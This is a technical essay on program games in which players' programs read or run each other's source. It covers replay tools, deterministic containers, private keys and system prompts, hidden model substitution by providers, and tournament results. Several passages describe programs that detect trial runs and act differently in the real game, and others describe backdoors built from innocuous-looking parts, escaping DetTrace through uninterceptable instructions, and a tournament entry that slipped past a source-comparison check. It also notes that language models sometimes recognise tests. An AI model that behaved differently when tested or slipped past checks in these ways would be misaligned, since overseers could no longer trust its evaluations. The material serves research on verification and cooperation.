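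**Record and replay.** A recorder saves every outside input a program receives while it runs, such as file contents and clock readings. Feeding the same inputs back from the same starting state reproduces the run exactly. O'Callahan and colleagues built rr, a recorder for unmodified Linux programs. Four of their five test workloads took between 1.49 and 1.79 times as long when recorded. The fifth, a software build that normally uses many processes in parallel, took 7.85 times as long, partly because rr runs only one thread at a time. An earlier VMware product recorded a whole single-processor virtual machine with about 5% overhead, according to *Themis* (2026), but the company later withdrew the feature.

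The reader has to act before the official run ends, so it can't use a recording of that run to choose its action. The recording can still settle a dispute about what the rival did. To make the trial run a reliable prediction, the referee would have to feed the inputs recorded during the trial into the official run.

Replaying a language-model opponent can mean two things. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording AI agents' runs, distinguishes sending the recorded inputs to a live model, which may answer differently, from reusing the model's stored answers. Only reusing the stored answers is sure to give the same result, but it doesn't show what the model would answer if asked again.

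**Deterministic containers.** A container is an isolated environment in which a program sees only the files and services it has been given. *Reproducible Containers* (Navarro Leija, Shiptoski and colleagues, 2020) describes DetTrace, a container that also controls time, randomness and the order in which processes run. When a program reads the clock, DetTrace returns a number based on how often the program has read it before. Timers expire at once and sleep requests do nothing, so a rival that sleeps for nine seconds would answer almost immediately. Everything that happens in the container depends only on the initial files and settings. If the referee used such a container with the same files for both runs, most rivals would in effect become self-contained.

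Navarro Leija and colleagues tested DetTrace by building software packages from the Debian operating system twice each, varying conditions such as the date, the time zone and the number of processors. Of 15,761 packages that could be built normally, only 24% came out identical without DetTrace, even after a tool stripped out timestamps. With DetTrace, 12,130 packages (77%) came out identical, including every package it finished building. The others took more than two hours or used features that DetTrace doesn't support. In a further test, 1,000 packages also came out identical on two machines with different processors and versions of Linux, after the researchers fixed one difference in how the machines reported directory sizes.

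DetTrace doesn't allow network connections, so it can't run an opponent that calls a language model on a remote server. It also can't run programs in which one thread repeatedly checks a condition until another thread changes it, and this was the most common known cause of failed builds.

The controls also slow programs down. Software builds took 3.49 times as long on average, because DetTrace has to intercept their frequent requests to the operating system. A biology program that mostly computes was less than 2% slower. A rival that normally runs for 9 seconds might therefore take about 9.2 seconds in the container if it mostly computes, or more than 31 if it makes requests as often as a software build, which is too long for a trial run limited to 10 seconds. Machine-learning programs that normally used 16 processor cores were 12 to 17 times slower, because DetTrace runs a program's threads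 one after another.

Meta (2022) has since released a successor called Hermit, which likewise intercepts a program's requests to Linux and replaces them with deterministic versions. Full control may not be practical for other kinds of program. *OneBarrier* (2026) replays servers after a failure only if they pass a four-question test, which excludes many programs whose threads share memory. For the excluded programs, it saves and restores copies of the whole process.

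Both rr and DetTrace assume that the programs they run are not hostile. That assumption is reasonable for software builds but less so for a program game, where the rival's author may benefit from escaping the controls. Navarro Leija and colleagues identify one family of processor instructions that DetTrace can't intercept. These instructions attempt a group of memory operations together and report whether the attempt failed, which can depend on when an unrelated interrupt arrives. DetTrace reports to programs that the processor lacks these instructions, so well-behaved programs don't use them. A rival that tries them anyway could get an input that differs between the two runs and use it to choose its action.

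## Information that only the rival's side holds

A container can give a program the same clock and files in every run, but someone has to supply the right contents, and a reader can't supply a password or instruction that only the rival's author knows.

### Identical inputs, identical actions

A simple lemma helps to sort the ways in which the trial run and the official run can disagree:

*If a deterministic program runs twice on the same inputs, on machines that interpret it in the same way, it returns the same action both times.*

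To prove the lemma, let the state of a run be everything in memory together with the current position in the code. Both runs start in the same state because the program and its inputs are the same. In a deterministic program each state fixes the next one, so if the two runs match after n steps, they also match after n + 1. By induction they match at every step, so if one halts, the other halts at the same step and returns the same action. The lemma also covers randomising programs if their random bits count as inputs.

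In *reformalizing pd*, a forum discussion from 2009, one commenter treats the lemma as obvious: anyone who knows a program's source and input can predict its output. Another points out that the machines must also match. If instruction 04 means "if equal" on one computer and "if not equal" on another, the same file can do opposite things. The p in a = p(s, r, t, e, k) must therefore stand for both the rival's source and whatever interprets it.

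The lemma implies that if the rival acts differently in the two runs, then something in that formula differed. It could be one or more of the random bits, the time, outside state, the private context k, the program p, and the text s, which the rival may receive only as a signal.

### A value the reader doesn't have

Suppose the rival's author publishes this program but keeps the value of `key`, which is 0 or 1, private:

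```
play('C' if len(text) % 2 == key else 'D')
```

The three-line reader has 79 characters, an odd number, so the remainder is 1. The rival cooperates with it if the key is 1 and defects if the key is 0. If the reader fills in 1 but the real key is 0, the trial run returns C and the official run returns D. The reader copies the C and earns 0. Both runs use the same rival code and the same reader source, but different keys.

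With only two possible keys, the reader can run the rival once with each. If both runs returned C, the key wouldn't matter against this reader, and premise 4 would hold. Here they return different actions, so the reader can only assign each action the probability it assigns to the matching key. If it assigns probability 0.9 to the key being 1, it should expect C with probability 0.9.

A rival could compute its random seed from a secret 128-bit key joined to its opponent's source. Such a key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to try. Without the key, the opponent can't use trial runs to predict the official run, so the comment-editing trick that beat the earlier seeded rival no longer works.

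The reader doesn't always need to know the key k, because premise 4 only requires k to have the same value in both runs. If the reader can send its own source code to a running copy of the rival's program that has the real key, it gets the right action without learning the key.

Private context can take several forms besides a key. A bargaining program might read a price limit from its *principal*, the person or company it acts for. A program might also keep a record of earlier dealings and defect against anyone who once defected against it. A programmer facing this rival may have records of their own dealings with it and could rebuild that part of its record, but not the part about other players.

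*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* suggests treating a large language model's architecture, weights, initial prompt and sampling parameters as parts of its program. A model with public weights can still have a private *system prompt*, the instructions that its operator places before every conversation. Two operators might deploy the same weights, one telling the model to cooperate with any program that copies its opponent and the other telling it to defect against everyone. A reader that has the weights but not the prompt can't tell which one it is facing. In games where the programs are prompts, the prompt is public but the weights may be private, so the reader needs access to the same model.

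The rival's side may want to reveal its private information. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) showed that disclosing such information conditionally can sustain efficient outcomes. For example, a program might reveal its principal's price limit only to opponents whose code would not exploit that information.

The reader then has to know that the revealed value is the real one, and a *commitment scheme* can help with this. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) defines it as a scheme in which the sender first publishes a string that fixes a bit without giving the receiver any information about it, and later reveals the bit in a way that proves it is the one fixed earlier. The string has to mix in random data, because if the sender published only a fingerprint of the bit, anyone could compute the fingerprints of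 0 and 1 and see which matched.

If the rival's side opens its commitment before the reader acts, the reader can use the real value in its trial run. If it opens the commitment afterwards, the reader can only check what happened. Either way, someone still has to make sure that the official run uses the committed value.

### Inputs that mark a run as a trial

By the lemma, a rival can behave differently in a trial run than in the real game only if some input differs. The rival's own source can be such an input if programs receive it as an argument.

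The rules of a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's source gave each program only its opponent's source, so a program that needed its own had to be a quine. Before the tournament, one participant called this needless complexity and suggested passing each program its own source as well. Someone replied that participants could then run any program and lie to it about its own source.

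Such a lie can mislead the person telling it. Here is the exact-copy program with its own source as a second argument, called `self`:

```
play('C' if text == self else 'D')
```

If the reader runs this program with the reader's source in both places, the two texts match and the trial run returns C. In the official run, the referee supplies the program's real source as `self`, so the program returns D.

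A rival can also set a trap for false arguments. It can rebuild its own text as a quine, store it as `me`, and compare the two:

```
play('D' if self == me else 'C')
```

A rival can check whether the `self` it receives matches its own source. It cooperates if the texts differ, because that marks the run as a trial, and defects in the official run, where they match. A program that only needs to predict the rival's move can avoid this problem by supplying the rival's real source as `self`.

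Some participants had a reason to give a program false source code. To find out whether a program X recognises itself by comparing text, one participant proposed running two disguised copies, Y and Z, that behave exactly like X against each other. If they don't cooperate, X probably relies on a text comparison. If programs receive their own source, the tester has to give Y the source of X in place of its own. But Y may run Z while deciding and pass it Z's real source, and that inner copy of Z can then detect the disguise.

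Another participant answered with a wrapper, a short program that ignores the `self` it receives and always passes X's original text to X. No check inside X can detect the wrapper, but an outside tester can, because the wrapped program never responds to changes in `self`. The organiser wasn't convinced that the proposed change was harmless and kept the original rule. A quine carries its source inside p, so a caller can falsify that source only by changing p.

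Participants also discussed whether a program could detect how deep in the call stack it was running. It can make nested calls until it hits the limit, and count them. The count may be lower in a trial run because the reader's own calls already use part of the stack. A reader that interprets the rival's code itself, instead of using the language's built-in evaluator, can control the limits and the clock that the rival encounters.

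*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* shows that the outcome of a game can depend on whether agents can tell the real game from a simulation. In the first version of its setup, a device simulates two agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and shows the result to the real agents before they play. The simulated agents have no simulation to watch, so any agent that has watched one knows it is in the real game. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium outcome.

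In the second version, the simulated agents also watch simulations, and so on. Each time, the device refuses to simulate with a small probability, such as 1%, which eventually ends the chain. An agent is now in the real game with probability only 0.01, however many simulations it has watched. Suppose both agents cooperate unless a simulation has shown the opponent defecting. With the payoffs used here, an agent that defects earns 5 if it is in the real game. Otherwise the opponent defects at every later level, and the real agent earns at most 1. Defecting therefore earns at most 0.05 + 0.99 = 1.04 on average, compared with 3 for cooperating, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

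Duclaux and colleagues note that testing deters opportunistic behaviour only if a program can't tell test inputs from real ones. Language models sometimes recognise tests.

### When the program shown is not the one that plays

The lemma also requires the same program in the trial run and the actual game. A player could show the reader a program that cooperates and submit one that defects. The trial run would correctly return what the first program does, but premise 1 would fail because the second program plays the game.

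One commenter in *reformalizing pd* objects to program games in general because they rely on a trusted third party to guarantee that each player's visible source is what actually runs. The real Prisoner's Dilemma has no such party, and the commenter says that seeing the source is useless without one. The original poster agrees that program games are a different game from the Prisoner's Dilemma, but defends them as a first model of agents that have some information about each other.

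The objection is right in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player facing the copying reader earns 3 by submitting the cooperative program they showed and 5 by secretly replacing it with one that defects, so the program shown gives no reason to expect cooperation. But "useless" is too strong for other games. In the coordination game, suppose a player shows a program that plays A and the reader responds with A. The player earns 2 by submitting that program and 0 by replacing it with one that plays B, so they have a good reason to submit it, even though the visible source is only an announcement.

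Three safeguards can tie the visible program to the one that plays, and they guarantee different things.

An organiser acts as referee and runs the same texts that the programs receive. This covers every step from source to action, but the players have to trust the organiser and the organiser's computer.

A *code hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. Finding a second file with the same fingerprint is impractical, so a player who publishes a hash before the game can't later show a different file without someone noticing. But the hash doesn't show that the player ran the original file in the game.

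*Hardware attestation* addresses that gap. A *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor, reports which code it has loaded and signs the report with a key built into the chip. Anyone with the published hash can check that the report matches it. They must still trust the chip's manufacturer, and the report covers only what the hardware measured, so k remains hidden if the hardware measured a model's weights but not the system prompt.

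A genuine program can also accept coded overrides from outside. The *reformalizing pd* discussion considers whether AI systems could inspect each other to rule out such programs. One commenter doubts that random inspections would work, because parts that look harmless separately can form a backdoor together. In terms of the formula, an override is a private input, and attesting to the code doesn't reveal what value that input will have.

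Someone can prove that a program hasn't changed without showing it to anyone. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) considers a designer who wants to keep a mechanism, such as the rules of an auction, secret. The designer commits to the hidden mechanism and later runs it. If the designer departs from it, a public check fails and the players find out. A rival's author could prove in the same way that the program hadn't been replaced, but the reader would have no program to run.

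### Substitution by model providers

Most users of large language models send queries to a provider and can't see which model answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied how a provider could advertise one model and serve a cheaper one, and whether users could tell. A provider might also have an honest motive, such as sending some requests to another version when the advertised one is busy.

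Many tests fail to detect a *quantised* model, a copy that stores its weights at lower precision to save memory. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish text written by four models from text written by their quantised copies. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% when the models were entirely different. Asking a model to identify itself is also unreliable. The models' answers gave their family and developer but rarely the correct size or precision, and a system prompt could make them claim to be another model.

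A provider can also vary which model answers. It might recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model, to pass the audit while saving money on the rest. Or it might choose at random for each query. Suppose it uses the advertised model 80% of the time, and that model plays C where the cheaper one plays D. A trial query and the official query then produce the same move only 68% of the time, as do two runs of the earlier rival that cooperated at random 80% of the time.

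Cai and colleagues found that token probabilities allow a stronger check than text alone, but not every provider reveals them. They suggest that trusted hardware could make proof possible if providers adopt it. *Zero-knowledge proofs*, which can show that a computation was correct without revealing the weights, still require a great deal of computation for large models. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) still describes audits based only on output behaviour as having limited robustness. *IMMACULATE* (2026) says that a practical audit has to keep the provider's weights and internal states confidential. Such an audit could confirm which model answers, but the reader would still have to do its trial run by querying the model.

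### A rival that receives only a signal

The rival may never receive the reader's source. One commenter in *reformalizing pd* imagines a trusted algorithm that checks whether a program begins with a particular block of code and reports only yes or no. If the rival's action depends only on this report, running the rival once on each answer reveals its whole policy. To find the rival's action in the game, the reader checks whether its own source begins with that block and runs the rival on the correct answer.

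Duclaux and colleagues (2026) generalise this in a model of *partial transparency*. Each program receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. A *transparency map*, τ, determines this belief from the opponent's actual program. If τ always assigns probability 1 to the correct program, the model reduces to an ordinary program game. If τ gives the same belief whatever the opponent submits, programs get no information about each other and the model reduces to the original game.

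The rival's action is now p(τ(s)) instead of p(s), so running the rival's program on the reader's source can give the wrong answer. Suppose the rival applies NiceProbeSimulator's test to every program it considers possible. It cooperates if the programs that pass have a total probability of at least 0.7, a threshold that Duclaux and colleagues call its *caution*. Suppose also that the signal can't distinguish the three-line reader from DefectBot, so the rival assigns probability 0.6 to the reader and 0.4 to DefectBot.

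| Belief given to the rival | Probability of programs that pass | Rival plays |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly the three-line reader | 1 | C |
| 0.6 three-line reader, 0.4 DefectBot | 0.6 | D |

A reader that identifies itself exactly in the trial run gets C, copies it and earns 0. To predict the official action, it has to apply τ to its own source and run the rival on the resulting belief, so it needs access to τ. If the rival's side forms its belief through private tests of the reader, the result is private context that the reader can't reproduce.

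One advantage of a coarse signal is that an author can make some edits to a draft without invalidating earlier trial runs. The bracket-counting rival reacted to a comment that changed nothing in the program. A signal based on syntax trees would have stayed the same, because Python discards comments when it builds the tree.

The same coarseness makes cooperation harder to sustain. If the rival's caution were 0.5, it would cooperate on the 0.6 belief. The author could then replace the three-line reader with DefectBot, which gives the rival the same belief, and earn 5. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program they submit and any belief it receives, they could get any action they like by submitting a different program that the opponent can't distinguish from it. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game has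 the same pure equilibrium outcomes as the original game.

The proof uses the identical-inputs lemma. If one player's action in an equilibrium were not a best reply to the other's, that player could switch to an indistinguishable program that plays the best reply. The opponent's program would receive the same belief as before and play the same action, so the player who switched would earn more. This contradicts the programs being in equilibrium.

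The theorem also makes precise the objection that a player could show one program and submit another. Such a player can change their action without changing what the opponent receives, so only the equilibria of the original game remain, such as mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Between these extremes, the opponent may notice a change only some of the time. Kovařík and colleagues describe a model by Halpern and Pass with *translucent players*, who tentatively settle on a strategy and risk being seen if they deviate from it. Suppose two players intend to cooperate, but if one switches to defection, the other notices with probability v and defects too. Switching earns 5(1 − v) + v = 5 − 4v on average, so cooperating, which earns 3, is at least as good when v is 1/2 or more.

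Duclaux and colleagues looked for a similar threshold in experiments with eight programs. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. With a signal based on how programs behave and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium led to mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. They also simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common, and every population reached full cooperation at 0.48.

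More cautious programs needed more transparency to cooperate. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 for a signal based on similarity between syntax trees. At a caution of 1, cooperation required full transparency. The sharp threshold depends partly on a convention, because the outcomes of some pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed the opposite answer to that problem, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but no longer through a single threshold.

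## What happened in tournaments with visible source code

In July 2013, members of the forum LessWrong entered 21 programs in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament where each program received its opponent's source code. Some entrants wrote elaborate programs that ran this code, but the three highest-scoring programs never read it.

### The 2013 rules and results

Each entry was a single function in Scheme, a language in which programs can easily handle other programs' code as data. Every pair of programs played one round, and each program had 10 seconds to return C or D. The organiser, AlexMennen, wanted nobody to gain by failing or by making an opponent fail, so he penalised failure more harshly than if it had counted as defection. A program that crashed or ran out of time got the payoff of a cooperator, while its opponent got the payoff of someone facing a defector. If the opponent defected,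 for example, it earned 1 and the failed program earned 0.

AlexMennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013) lists Margaret Sy first with 39 points, rpglover64 second with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT third with 36. All three programs ignored the opponent's source code and chose moves at random. Sy's defected 80% of the time and the other two 50%.

A commenter then ran the whole tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores:

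| Entrant | Program | First tournament | Average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperates only with plain cooperators | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | Copies opponents that pass a check | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Defects with probability 0.8 | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | Runs opponents and looks for altered copies | 34 | 34.37 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Tosses a fair coin | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | Tosses a fair coin | 38 | 32.03 |
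| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | 24 | 26.12 |
| oaz | Always cooperates | 26 | 26.10 |
| Sean Nolan | Always cooperates | 28 | 26.06 |

The last three programs were identical. Their scores in the first tournament differed by up to 4 points because some of their opponents acted at random, but their averages differed by only 0.06. A gap of 3 or 4 points in a single tournament is therefore weak evidence of which program is better. The averages also contain some noise, since those of the two coin-tossing programs differed by 0.45.

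One commenter pointed out that rankings from a single tournament favour programs with variable scores, because a lucky result can put them on top. A fourth random program, by itaibn, scored 34 in the first tournament and averaged 28.42 in the repetitions. All four random entries scored 3.5 to 6 points higher in the first tournament than they averaged in the repetitions. Luck is the simplest explanation, but a difference between the computers may have contributed, because several entries used timers.

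Sy's program still averaged third, so luck does not explain its whole score. It defected in most games, as did the two programs that overtook it.

### How four of the entries worked

Quinn cooperated with the three programs that always cooperate. Against every other program, it waited nine seconds and defected. Its action depended on the opponent's source, so an opponent that ran Quinn once on its own source would have received the correct answer, D, one second before the time limit.

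The wait in Quinn's program made opponents that needed to run it twice time out. HonoreDB's entry ran each opponent twice on a disguised DefectBot before choosing a move. Two runs of Quinn's program take 18 seconds, so HonoreDB's entry ran out of time and earned 0 points instead of the 1 it would have got by defecting. Quinn expected such opponents to defect anyway and wanted to lower their scores. The wait gained Quinn no points, but lowering rivals' scores helped because only rank counted in the contest.

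Quinn's program also cooperates with plain cooperators as a trick. The tournament announcement included a sample entry that, like NiceProbeSimulator, cooperates with any program that cooperates with CooperateBot. Quinn's program passes that test without waiting, then defects in the official run. The test fails because it runs the opponent against CooperateBot instead of the program doing the testing, so premise 2 does not hold.

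Quinn had also heard that some players might delete the waiting instruction before running an opponent. The program therefore measured elapsed time to mislead any player who did this, but none did.

selbram entered a version of MimicBot that cooperated outright 1 time in 100. MimicBot follows the same rule as the ε-grounded fair bot, and a participant had described it in the discussion before the tournament, five years before Oesterheld's paper.

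selbram added a check that the opponent could reproduce its own source correctly. The check was meant to make the entry defect against programs that cooperate unconditionally or act at random, because those have no reason to carry their own source. It is a rough way to separate a rival that rewards copying from one that would cooperate anyway.

selbram expected many other MimicBots and a lot of mutual cooperation. In the first tournament, however, the program never cooperated in an official run. Another participant examined the programs that had cooperated with it and found that all but two would always have cooperated with a plain DefectBot too. Its high score therefore owed little to running its opponents.

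Premise 4 failed for Margaret Sy's program because a trial run and the official run drew different random numbers. If a reader ran it once and copied the result, the trial run would return C with probability 0.2 and the official run would return D with probability 0.8, so the reader would cooperate while Sy's program defected in 16% of games. Against the coin-tossing programs, this would happen in 25% of games.

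A program that read its opponent's source could have avoided this loss without predicting the draw. It only had to recognise that the opponent was random and defect, since defection earns more against any program that ignores its opponent. One commenter suggested searching the source for the word "random" or running the opponent ten times. The second test works even on disguised code like itaibn's, because ten runs of a program that tosses a coin all agree only about 0.2% of the time. One entrant would have added such a test but hadn't expected so many random programs, and found loops in Lisp (the family of languages that includes Scheme) too much trouble.

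BloodyShrimp's entry exploited opponents that tested it against inexact copies of themselves. Before the tournament, participants had discussed a copying program that avoids the regress by running its opponent on a copy of itself with a lower counter. The copy whose counter reaches zero cooperates. Because the counter changes, each copy's text differs slightly from that of the program that made it. BloodyShrimp's entry stored the length of its opponent's source, passed that number to an altered copy of itself, and had the copy defect if it met a program of a different length.

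BloodyShrimp's description implies that a game against the sample entry from the announcement would go like this:

1. In its official run, BloodyShrimp's program stores the length of the sample entry and runs it on an altered copy of itself.
2. The sample entry tests that copy on CooperateBot. CooperateBot's length doesn't match the stored number, so the copy defects.
3. The sample entry therefore returns D, and BloodyShrimp's program copies the D.
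4. In its own official run, the sample entry tests BloodyShrimp's original program on CooperateBot. The original has no stored length to compare, so it runs CooperateBot, gets C and returns C.
5. The sample entry cooperates, and BloodyShrimp's program gets the highest payoff.

In the trial run, BloodyShrimp's program supplied an altered copy instead of its own source, so the run predicted D although the rival went on to play C. The wrong prediction was useful here. BloodyShrimp designed the trick for programs that count down, but most of the cooperators it worked against used simple tests like this rival's.

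BloodyShrimp's program was also one of four long entries that used threads, which let a Scheme program stop a run after a set time. Several entries used such timers to stop running slow opponents' programs and then defect. A timer protects a reader when premise 3 fails, and defecting was the right choice against Quinn's program anyway.

Another of those four, by nshepperd, failed because of an ordinary bug. It simulated its opponents with its own version of `eval`, Scheme's command for executing code. Unlike the `eval` in the official run, that version didn't accept an optional argument it needed, so the program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that itself used `eval`, including the opponents that ran other programs.

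### Repeated rounds

In several later tournaments, each pair of programs played many rounds. A program's action a then depends on both the opponent's source code s and the list of earlier moves h, so a = p(s, h). After ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, or about a million, and running the opponent's program once shows its move after only one of them.

If the other premises hold, a program that reads its rival's source code can still predict the next move by running the rival on the actual history. But it also has to predict how its own move will affect later rounds, which requires running the rival on histories that haven't happened yet.

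In a LessWrong tournament the following year, matches lasted 100 rounds and programs could run their opponents. One entry, DMRB, first tested whether its opponent simulated the programs it played. It ran the opponent against a program that never answers, because an opponent that simulated this program would get stuck and fail to reply within a time limit. DMRB played tit for tat against opponents that simulated, and searched a few rounds ahead for the highest-scoring moves against the rest. Only three entries didn't simulate, and DMRB's author thought plain tit for tat would have done about as well.

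This search led DMRB to defect in the last round against opponents that did not simulate. The entry SimpleTFTSeerBot simulated a final round against its opponents at the start of each match. DMRB defected in that simulation, so SimpleTFTSeerBot defected from the first round, and both programs lost the gains from cooperating.

One participant described a rule that uses such simulations to protect cooperation:

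- If either player has defected, defect for the rest of the match.
- In round 98, run the opponent to see whether it would defect in round 99 or 100 after cooperation up to that point. If it would, or if the run takes too long, defect.
- Otherwise, cooperate.

With the payoffs in this report's examples, defecting in round 98 gains 2 points immediately but loses 4 over the last two rounds. Waiting until round 99 or 100 doesn't help, because a program following the rule detects the plan in round 98. Two programs that follow the rule can run each other without looping forever, because each simulates only later rounds and the number of rounds is finite.

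Programs in *The Darwin Game* (2020) could read and run their opponents' source code. In each turn, both programs chose a whole number from 0 to 5, and each scored its own number if the two numbers added up to 5 or less. Matches lasted at least 100 turns, and successful programs received more copies in the next generation.

An entrant called Multicore wrote a program that simulated every sequence of 2s and 3s it could play over the next few turns and chose the one that earned the most. The number of sequences doubles with each extra turn, so looking ten turns ahead requires 1,024 simulations. A short search also does badly against a program that plays 3 until its opponent resists, because giving in earns more over a few turns but resisting earns more over a hundred.

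Multicore also worried that opponents might be random or slow, or might contain code that would disqualify anyone who ran it. So Multicore's program simulated only opponents with at most two opening brackets in their source code. Every entry needed two to define its required functions, so a program that met this limit had none left for calling a random-number generator or inspecting its surroundings. Multicore thought someone might still be able to hide a trap in such a program, but nobody else knew about the rule in advance.

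The final instalment of *The Darwin Game* records that Multicore's program displaced all the others, only partly because of simulation. Multicore had joined a group of entrants whose programs cooperated with one another after comparing source text, and then found a way around the comparison. The group's check split the text into lines at an obscure control character that Python doesn't treat as a line ending. Multicore's program therefore passed the check, but Python treated much of the agreed code as one long comment and ran Multicore's own code instead.

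Multicore also won a later tournament, *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, on the prediction-market site Manifold. Users submitted JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters, which played matches of 1 to 100 rounds. The organiser, Isaac King, had 42 valid entries. If all of them had always cooperated, each would have scored 84. Only Multicore's program exceeded that, with 85.5. It also came first when scores were averaged over 100 repetitions, so this result is more secure than Sy's win in 2013.

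In each round, Multicore's program ran its opponent three times to find the opponent's current move and its next two moves if Multicore's program defected twice in a row. If the opponent would cooperate and then defect twice, Multicore's program played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected. It therefore exploited CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and cooperated with tit for tat.

This tests whether the rival would still cooperate if the reader defected, which Oesterheld found hard to test in a one-shot game. It is easier with repeated rounds because the reader can give the rival an invented history in which the reader has defected. The program also gave its rivals tit for tat's source code instead of its own, so it could have misjudged a rival that responded to source code rather than past moves.

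Some entries tried to detect simulations by looking for traces of the function King had provided for running other programs. Multicore's program avoided leaving these traces by rebuilding the procedure King used for official runs. Running an opponent also risked disqualification, because King disqualified any program that returned an error or took more than a second. He also removed one entry for simulating another.

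### How the other entries affect the ranking

The 2013 field contained four random programs and three that always cooperated, which together made up a third of the entries. Defecting scores well against both kinds. If the field had included more MimicBots, selbram's program would have had more partners to cooperate with.

One participant who entered an always-cooperating program had first tested it in a simulated tournament against strategies that participants had discussed in public. It ranked fairly high there because many of those strategies checked how an opponent treated CooperateBot, but it finished near the bottom of the real tournament. In *The Darwin Game*, a trial with eight programs ended with Multicore's program and two others in roughly equal numbers, but in the full game Multicore's program eliminated all the others.

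A commenter on the 2013 results thought that the most serious entrants had prepared for one another and neglected the simple programs. The commenter believed that a program could have won easily by defecting against anything that didn't examine its code and being hard to exploit otherwise. BloodyShrimp largely agreed, but added that some entrants missed chances to exploit simple programs because they were trying to trick complex ones.

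The entrants were also amateurs working in a language that many of them didn't know. One noticed before submitting that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, but left it unchanged. Another said they chose to always cooperate partly to avoid writing anything harder in Scheme. The tournament is therefore weak evidence of how well programs that run their opponents could do if competent programmers wrote them.

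Twenty-one entries are few for such a varied game. By comparison, *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) describes a tournament with more than 250 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, held to test how far the conclusions of Robert Axelrod's early tournaments generalise. Those strategies respond to past moves, not source code.

Tournament entrants can also affect rankings by cooperating with each other. In the Manifold tournament, some users submitted programs that cooperated only with particular entries, which raised those entries' scores. Multicore calculated that removing these points would not have changed the order of the top five.

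### Descriptions instead of programs

In 2025, the organiser of the Open Strategy Dictator Game replaced programs with strategies that participants describe in a few paragraphs of ordinary language. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads both players' descriptions and decides how one of them, the dictator, divides a fixed amount between the two. The recipient makes no decision, but every strategy plays both roles against the others, so a dictator can be generous to strategies that would be generous in return.

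The organiser thought that programs had proved unworkable for such contests, because a program complex enough to analyse its opponent is itself hard to analyse. This fairly describes the trouble many entrants had in 2013, but it is less convincing as an objection to running an opponent's program. Multicore's winning program fitted into 240 characters and didn't have to analyse its rivals' code.

In a tournament where strategies are described in natural language, a commenter expected participants to write descriptions that manipulate the model into favouring them regardless of the opponent's strategy. The organiser replied that a person reviews every description and rejects clear attempts to do this.

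## How to tell whether one run is enough

A program that has run its opponent once has a single result, C or D. If the result is C, the opponent may be `play('C')`, which will cooperate again in the official run, or `play('C' if random() < 0.8 else 'D')`, which may not. Both can return C, so the result alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

### A fact about pairs of runs

Farzan and Vandikas (2019), in *Automated Hypersafety Verification*, use determinism as an example of a property that no single run can refute. Showing that a program is nondeterministic requires two runs on the same input that produce different outputs. In a program game, "the same input" means the same source code s. By the identical-inputs lemma, two such runs must have differed in some extra input, such as the random bits or the clock.

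Long before anyone applied the idea to program games, *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined *noninterference* for computers with several users. One group of users, using certain commands, doesn't interfere with another group if nothing the first group does with those commands affects what the second group sees. This holds if deleting the first group's uses of those commands from any sequence of commands leaves the second group's view unchanged. For example, if creating, changing and deleting a certain file doesn't interfere with a user, and the file didn't exist at the start, then it will always appear to that user not to exist, whatever other people have done with it.

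In a program game, the extra inputs take the place of the first group's commands, and the rival's action takes the place of what the second group sees. The extra inputs don't interfere with the rival's action against the reader if

p(s, r, t, e, k) = p(s, r′, t′, e′, k′)

for all values of the extra inputs. A self-contained rival satisfies this for every s, but the reader needs it only for its own source.

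A rule such as "never write to the network after reading a file" can be checked one run at a time, since a single bad run breaks it. Noninterference can't, as Clarkson and Schneider explain in *Hyperproperties* (2009), because whether one run is acceptable depends on what happens in another. They call requirements on whole sets of runs *hyperproperties*. A requirement is *k-safety* if every violation can be exposed by at most k runs. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) notes that noninterference is 2-safety but not 1-safety.

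If two runs give different results, extra inputs matter, but matching results don't rule this out. A rival that cooperates 80% of the time will often return C twice in a row. A second run also tests only the inputs that changed since the first, so a rival that plays C only before noon will return C at both 10:00 and 10:01. If the rival needs a secret key and the reader invents one, every rerun with that key will return the same move, which may be wrong.

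Software testers have the same problem with *flaky* tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on unchanged code. Deliberately changing the conditions between runs helps. The researchers in the Debian experiment varied the dates, time zones and numbers of processors.

Two runs that return different actions also don't show which input caused the difference. Suppose a rival has a secret key but ignores it and tosses a coin. Runs with two different keys may return different actions, which makes the key seem to affect the action. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) gives a program that violates simple noninterference because its output depends on nondeterministic choices.

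A weaker requirement, generalised noninterference, allows for such choices. It holds if, for any two runs, there is a third with the secret inputs of one and the visible behaviour of the other. No finite number of runs can refute this, because a later run might be the missing third. To find out whether the key matters, a reader can instead keep the random seed fixed and change only the key.

### Recording what the rival reads

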